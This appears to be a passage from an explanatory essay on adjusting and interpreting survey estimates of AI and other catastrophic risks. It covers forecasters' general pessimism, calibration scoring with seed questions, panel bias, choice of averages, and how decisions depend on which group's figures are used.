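Taking Cal's 73% literally would be a mistake. He has probably thought harder about AI than about the other risks, so an error in his estimates of those risks may not extend to his AI estimate. But in every row, Cal's odds are almost 11 times Ana's, and Ana's are only about 1.15 times Ben's. The answers determine how far apart the adjusted figures are, but not how high any of them should be.

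A survey average is a convenient reference level, but it depends on who took part. The XPT's experts and superforecasters differed by 0.93 in log-odds on a catastrophe of any kind, so switching the reference from one group to the other would change the odds in every adjusted figure by a factor of 2.5.

Three risks also give only a rough measure of someone's general level. Suppose that people's log-odds for each risk have a standard deviation of 2.30, and that half the variance comes from the person effect. A quarter of the variance in people's average offsets over three risks then comes from their particular views of those risks, so the best estimate of a person effect is three-quarters of the measured offset. For Ana this is 1.78. Subtracting it from her log-odds for AI gives about 4%, compared with 2.3% when the full offset is subtracted.

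### How much to remove

If Ana's figures are high because of how she uses numbers, the reader should correct them in full, since she and Ben hold the same opinion and only express it with different numbers. The correction will usually be downward. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* reviews research that found people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. Ben may do this too, so his figures might also need lowering.

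Subtracting the same amount from every estimate is a poor way to correct such a habit. Dee and Eli, the invented pair who agree in words but not in numbers, differ by an average of 3.63 in log-odds on the three risks other than AI. Subtracting that from Dee's 20% for AI gives 0.7%, although Eli expresses the same opinion as 10%. The correction is too large because Dee's habit affects the smallest probabilities most. Using only their gap on nuclear war, the risk closest in probability to AI, gives 4.6%, which is still too low but much closer to Eli's figure. The best questions for correcting a figure of 20% are others that the person also answers with about 20%.

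A reader should correct only partially for mood and temperament. A bad mood on the day of the survey provides no information about AI, so a reader who could measure its effect should remove all of it. A lasting anxious temperament is harder to correct for, because it may also help a person notice real dangers that calmer people miss. A reader could subtract only the share of the offset that seems unrelated to evidence. Someone who attributes 40% of Ana's offset to habits and mood would subtract 0.95 and arrive at about 9%. The 40% is a guess, but stating it lets others see what the adjusted figure depends on.

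If Ana's estimates rest on a reasoned belief that the world is fragile, her figure needs no correction for pessimism. A reader with different evidence about fragility can still replace her belief with their own. In the earlier example with two kinds of world, a reader who is 50% rather than 90% sure that the world is fragile should use 10.5% for AI instead of 18.1%. Experts could make this possible by giving a separate estimate for each kind of world.

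The reader should also count the belief only once. For example, the reader might start out thinking that a fragile world and a resilient one are equally likely, and treat each of Ana's four high estimates as separate evidence that is twice as likely if the world is fragile. Together, the four estimates would make the reader 94% sure that the world is fragile. If all four follow from one opinion about institutions, they amount to one piece of evidence, and the reader should be only 67% sure.

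### Questions with known answers

To find the right reference level, researchers could ask experts questions whose answers are already known. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, uses such questions to weight experts. As Calleo (2026) describes in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, an analyst asks "seed" questions about quantities that the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert usually gives three figures, which the expert thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

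With 20 seeds, about one true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one above the high figure. An expert's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by luck, depart from this pattern at least as much as that expert did. The model multiplies this score by another for how narrow the expert's ranges are, and uses the product as the expert's weight in the combined forecast. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

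An expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 true values in the four ranges would get a calibration score of about 0.62. One whose guesses were usually too high, with 6, 11, 3 and 0, would get about 0.0002. If their ranges were equally narrow, the first would have more than 2,000 times the weight of the second. The classical model therefore gives little or no weight to experts who are consistently too high, but it doesn't lower their figures. An analyst could use the same seeds to work out a correction, by measuring how far the true values fell below the second expert's middle figures, as 17 of the 20 did.

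*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison across 45 studies in which Cooke's weights scored better than equal weights in 44. However, the researchers scored the results with the same formula and seed questions they had used to set the weights. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the weights work for other questions, and a forecast about AI in 2100 is very different from any seed question.

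Measuring calibration also takes many seed questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites research showing that ten are too few to tell whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between calibrations would take 1,546 judgments.

Adding similar questions may not help much. If the answers to several seeds depend on the same trend, one surprise can make every expert look badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, a test that used the usual score and was meant to reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The XPT's questions about AI benchmarks were also dependent in this way. Analysts prefer seeds that resemble the question they care about, but these are also more likely to depend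 on one another.

This is harder for disasters because so few have happened. One possible seed is the record of biological attacks, where the midpoints of experts' forecasts implied 2.75 attacks and apparently only one happened. One attack is too little evidence to support dividing those experts' estimates by 2.75, because a count of one is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6. The record could therefore justify anything from dividing the estimates by about 100 to doubling them.

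High estimates are easier to check than low ones. If events to which Ana gives 20% happen 2% of the time, 50 such questions would almost certainly reveal it, because about one event would happen instead of ten. If Ben gives events 0.1%, an analyst would need about 300 such questions, with none of the events happening, to have clear evidence for his figure over 1%. Questions about everyday events can test whether Ana uses "20%" as other people do, but they can't show whether she is right about AI or about how fragile societies are.

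Asking people to estimate known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, can test how they handle much smaller numbers. A forum comment, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, proposes weighting each XPT participant's answers by their skill with small probabilities, or leaving out those who handle them badly. If this made the estimates for AI, nuclear war and natural catastrophes less correlated, the way participants handle small probabilities would probably explain part of the general pessimism factor.

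The Forecasting Research Institute found that accuracy on the XPT's resolved questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-run risk, so those questions don't yet justify adjusting anyone's estimate.

### Panels and averages

Most readers see a panel's average rather than one person's estimate. Averaging can remove much of the individual error. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median XPT forecast on the resolved questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. Person effects also largely cancel in a random sample, because some people estimate high and others low. If people's odds typically differ from the population average by a factor of ten, averaging the log-odds of 25 randomly chosen people will typically give odds that differ from it by a factor of only 1.6. However, the population average may itself be wrong.

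Members of a panel recruited for its concern about catastrophes, however, tend to all give high estimates. If half the variance in log-odds comes from the person effect, a panel drawn entirely from the most pessimistic third of people would have average odds about six times the population's, whether it had 20 members or 2,000. If only half its members came from that third and the rest were a random sample of the population, its average odds would still be about 2.4 times the population's.

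Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for panels of this kind. If each judge's bias has variance σ² and any two judges' biases correlate at ρ, the variance of the average bias of k judges is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]. Adding judges can't bring this below σ²ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, twelve judges reduce bias only as much as 1.1 independent judges would. Their one-off errors still cancel, so the panel looks much more precise than a single member but is almost as biased.

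Asking one person about more risks has a similar limit. The variance of one person's average over K risks, measured from the average level of each risk, is σ_P² + σ_R²/K, where σ_P² is the variance of the person effect and σ_R² is the variance of the risk-specific part. If the two variances are equal and a person's odds typically differ from the average by a factor of ten on a single risk, the factor falls to 5.5 for an average over ten risks and never goes below 5.1, however many risks are added. Ten estimates from Ana would measure her general level well without making that level more likely to be right.

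Discussion within a panel can make its forecasts worse. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites evidence that when people see one another's predictions, their own become more correlated and the group can become less accurate. The XPT's participants, however, hardly converged.

Asking a panel's members to predict one another's answers may help to correct for the information they share. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) recommends multiplying the panel's average estimate by three and subtracting twice the average that members predict for their peers. If the panel's average is 10% and its members predict 12%, the corrected figure is 6%. The idea is that people rely more on shared information when they predict others' answers than when they give their own, so the difference between the two averages can be used to reduce its influence. The correction can't detect pessimism that members share and recognise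 in each other, because they would predict one another correctly. It can also give a negative answer when probabilities are small. For example, an average of 2% and a prediction of 4% would give −2%, so an analyst would have to adapt the method, perhaps by working in log-odds.

The choice of average matters too, but much less than the choice of which individual to trust. Grilo compared the spread of the XPT's forecasts with the differences between four common averages, including the mean, the median and the geometric mean. The ratios in the table are for annual risk up to 2100 and leave out answers of exactly zero.

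| Cause of extinction | 95th percentile forecast divided by 5th | Highest average divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 67,600 | 12 |
| AI | 489,000 | 22 |
| Nuclear war | 5,760 | 22 |
| Natural causes | 66,500 | 179 |

Not all of this spread reflects general pessimism. But even if the person effect accounted for only half the variance in log-odds for AI, it alone would make the 95th percentile about 10,000 times as high as the 5th. Grilo concludes that the level of optimism or pessimism matters much more than the averaging method.

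That is true when choosing between individuals, but not necessarily when choosing between groups. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI is eight times the superforecasters', which is less than the 22-fold difference between averages. For AI, the geometric mean of the annual risks gives about 0.4% by 2100, and the ordinary mean gives about 9%. The ordinary mean is higher because a few very worried people dominate it. Choosing an average therefore partly means deciding how much influence people with large person effects should have.

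A narrow margin of error around an expert estimate may be misleading. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025. On average, the experts saw a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years if organisations and governments took no additional AI-specific precautions, with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval reflects how much the average might vary with a different sample of similar people, but not how pessimistic such people are as a group. Of the 826 experts whose responses the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey, and other participants nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer in this way may be more concerned than experts in general.

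### Ranking risks and setting budgets

How much Ana's general level matters depends on the decision. A foundation with a fixed budget might divide it among the four risks in proportion to their probabilities. It would give AI about 50% of the money using either Ana's or Ben's estimates, and 91% using Cal's. Ana and Ben disagree tenfold about how dangerous the world is, but this hardly affects the division, which depends mostly on the risk-specific part.

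A government setting its total AI safety budget would group Ana, Ben and Cal differently. Suppose a programme would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by one hundredth of its present level, and a catastrophe would kill 800 million people. The programme would save an expected 1.6 million lives if the present chance is 20%, as Ana and Cal estimate, and 160,000 if it is 2%, as Ben estimates. If the government is willing to pay $1 million per life, a $500 billion programme is worth funding on Ana's and Cal's figures but not on Ben's, and removing Ana's person effect would reverse the decision based on her figure.

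*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, makes a similar distinction about mathematical models of AI risk. Two models may give very different estimates of annual damage but the same answer about which safety measures are most useful. The report suggests that enforcing a limit on risk may require cautious, upper-bound estimates, but rough ones may be enough for choosing priorities. It also notes that nobody can check the overall level against past AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. For now, a reader has better reason to trust a panel's ranking than the overall level of its estimates.

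A shared bias cancels out of a ranking only if the same people judge every risk. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. If the specialists in one AI risk were more pessimistic in general than the specialists in another, the first risk would rank higher even if it were no more dangerous. An analyst could reduce this problem by comparing two risks using only the ratings of people who rated both.

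How far a risk must fall to meet a target depends on the estimate a reader starts from. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger gave the example of a policy to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe below 5%. The world needs to cut the risk by more than half if the XPT experts' figure of 12% is right, but has already met the target if the superforecasters' 2% is right.

### Checking a decision against both figures

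Karger advised against choosing between experts and superforecasters where possible. He suggested working through a decision with each group's estimate, for instance 3% and 0.3% for extinction from AI. If the same option comes out best both times, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. If the answer changes, the reader should be much less confident in it. He also thought the two groups might agree on some policies despite their different estimates, such as making AI developers legally liable for harm.

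In a report on the value of science, Clancy asked whether faster scientific progress is worth having if it also lets terrorists engineer deadly viruses sooner. He compared the gains in income and health with the expected deaths. The gains are larger unless the new dangers raise annual mortality by more than roughly 0.15%. The experts' forecasts imply about 20 times as many deaths as the superforecasters' do, but both are well below that limit. Leaving extinction aside, the case for faster science therefore holds whichever group is right.

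Including extinction changes this. Under the experts' estimates, faster science does more harm than good if humanity's long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. The threshold is about 20,000 to 100,000 years under the superforecasters' estimates. Many people would put the future's value between these ranges, so their view of faster science depends on which forecasters they believe.

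If the break-even threshold is inversely proportional to the risk, averaging the two groups' estimates with Clancy's 3 in 4 weight on the superforecasters gives a threshold of roughly 400 to 2,000 years. That is much closer to the experts' range than to the superforecasters'.

Clancy distrusts models that go far beyond historical experience, so he does not base his recommendation on this kind of average. He instead estimates about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. That figure combines a 1 in 4 chance that the experts are right, an even chance that new discoveries would affect when the danger arrives, and an even chance that faster science would not help end it. He recommends funding scientific progress and protection against new technologies as separate goals. Funding protection is easier to defend under both sets of forecasts than slowing science, which is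 worthwhile only if the risk is high.

### What to ask of a published figure

Saeri and colleagues' 21.5% illustrates the questions worth asking about any published estimate of AI risk.

- What exactly would have to happen, and by when? Their catastrophes include any event that kills more than a million people or costs over $100 billion by September 2030. An XPT catastrophe would have to kill about 800 million people, so the two surveys' figures aren't comparable.
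- What did the same people say about dangers unrelated to AI? This survey asked only about AI, so no one can use it to estimate the experts' general pessimism.
- Who chose to take part, and who declined? A larger panel does not remove pessimism that its members share.
- Is the figure a mean or a median? The 21.5% is a mean, which a minority of very high answers can raise.
- How did the researchers ask for the number? Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no opinion who divided them equally would give 20% to catastrophe.
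- What reasons did people give, and do several of their estimates depend on the same one?
- Would the decision change if the figure were ten times lower? A case for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities might be just as good at 2%, but a claim that the risk exceeds a 10% limit would fail.
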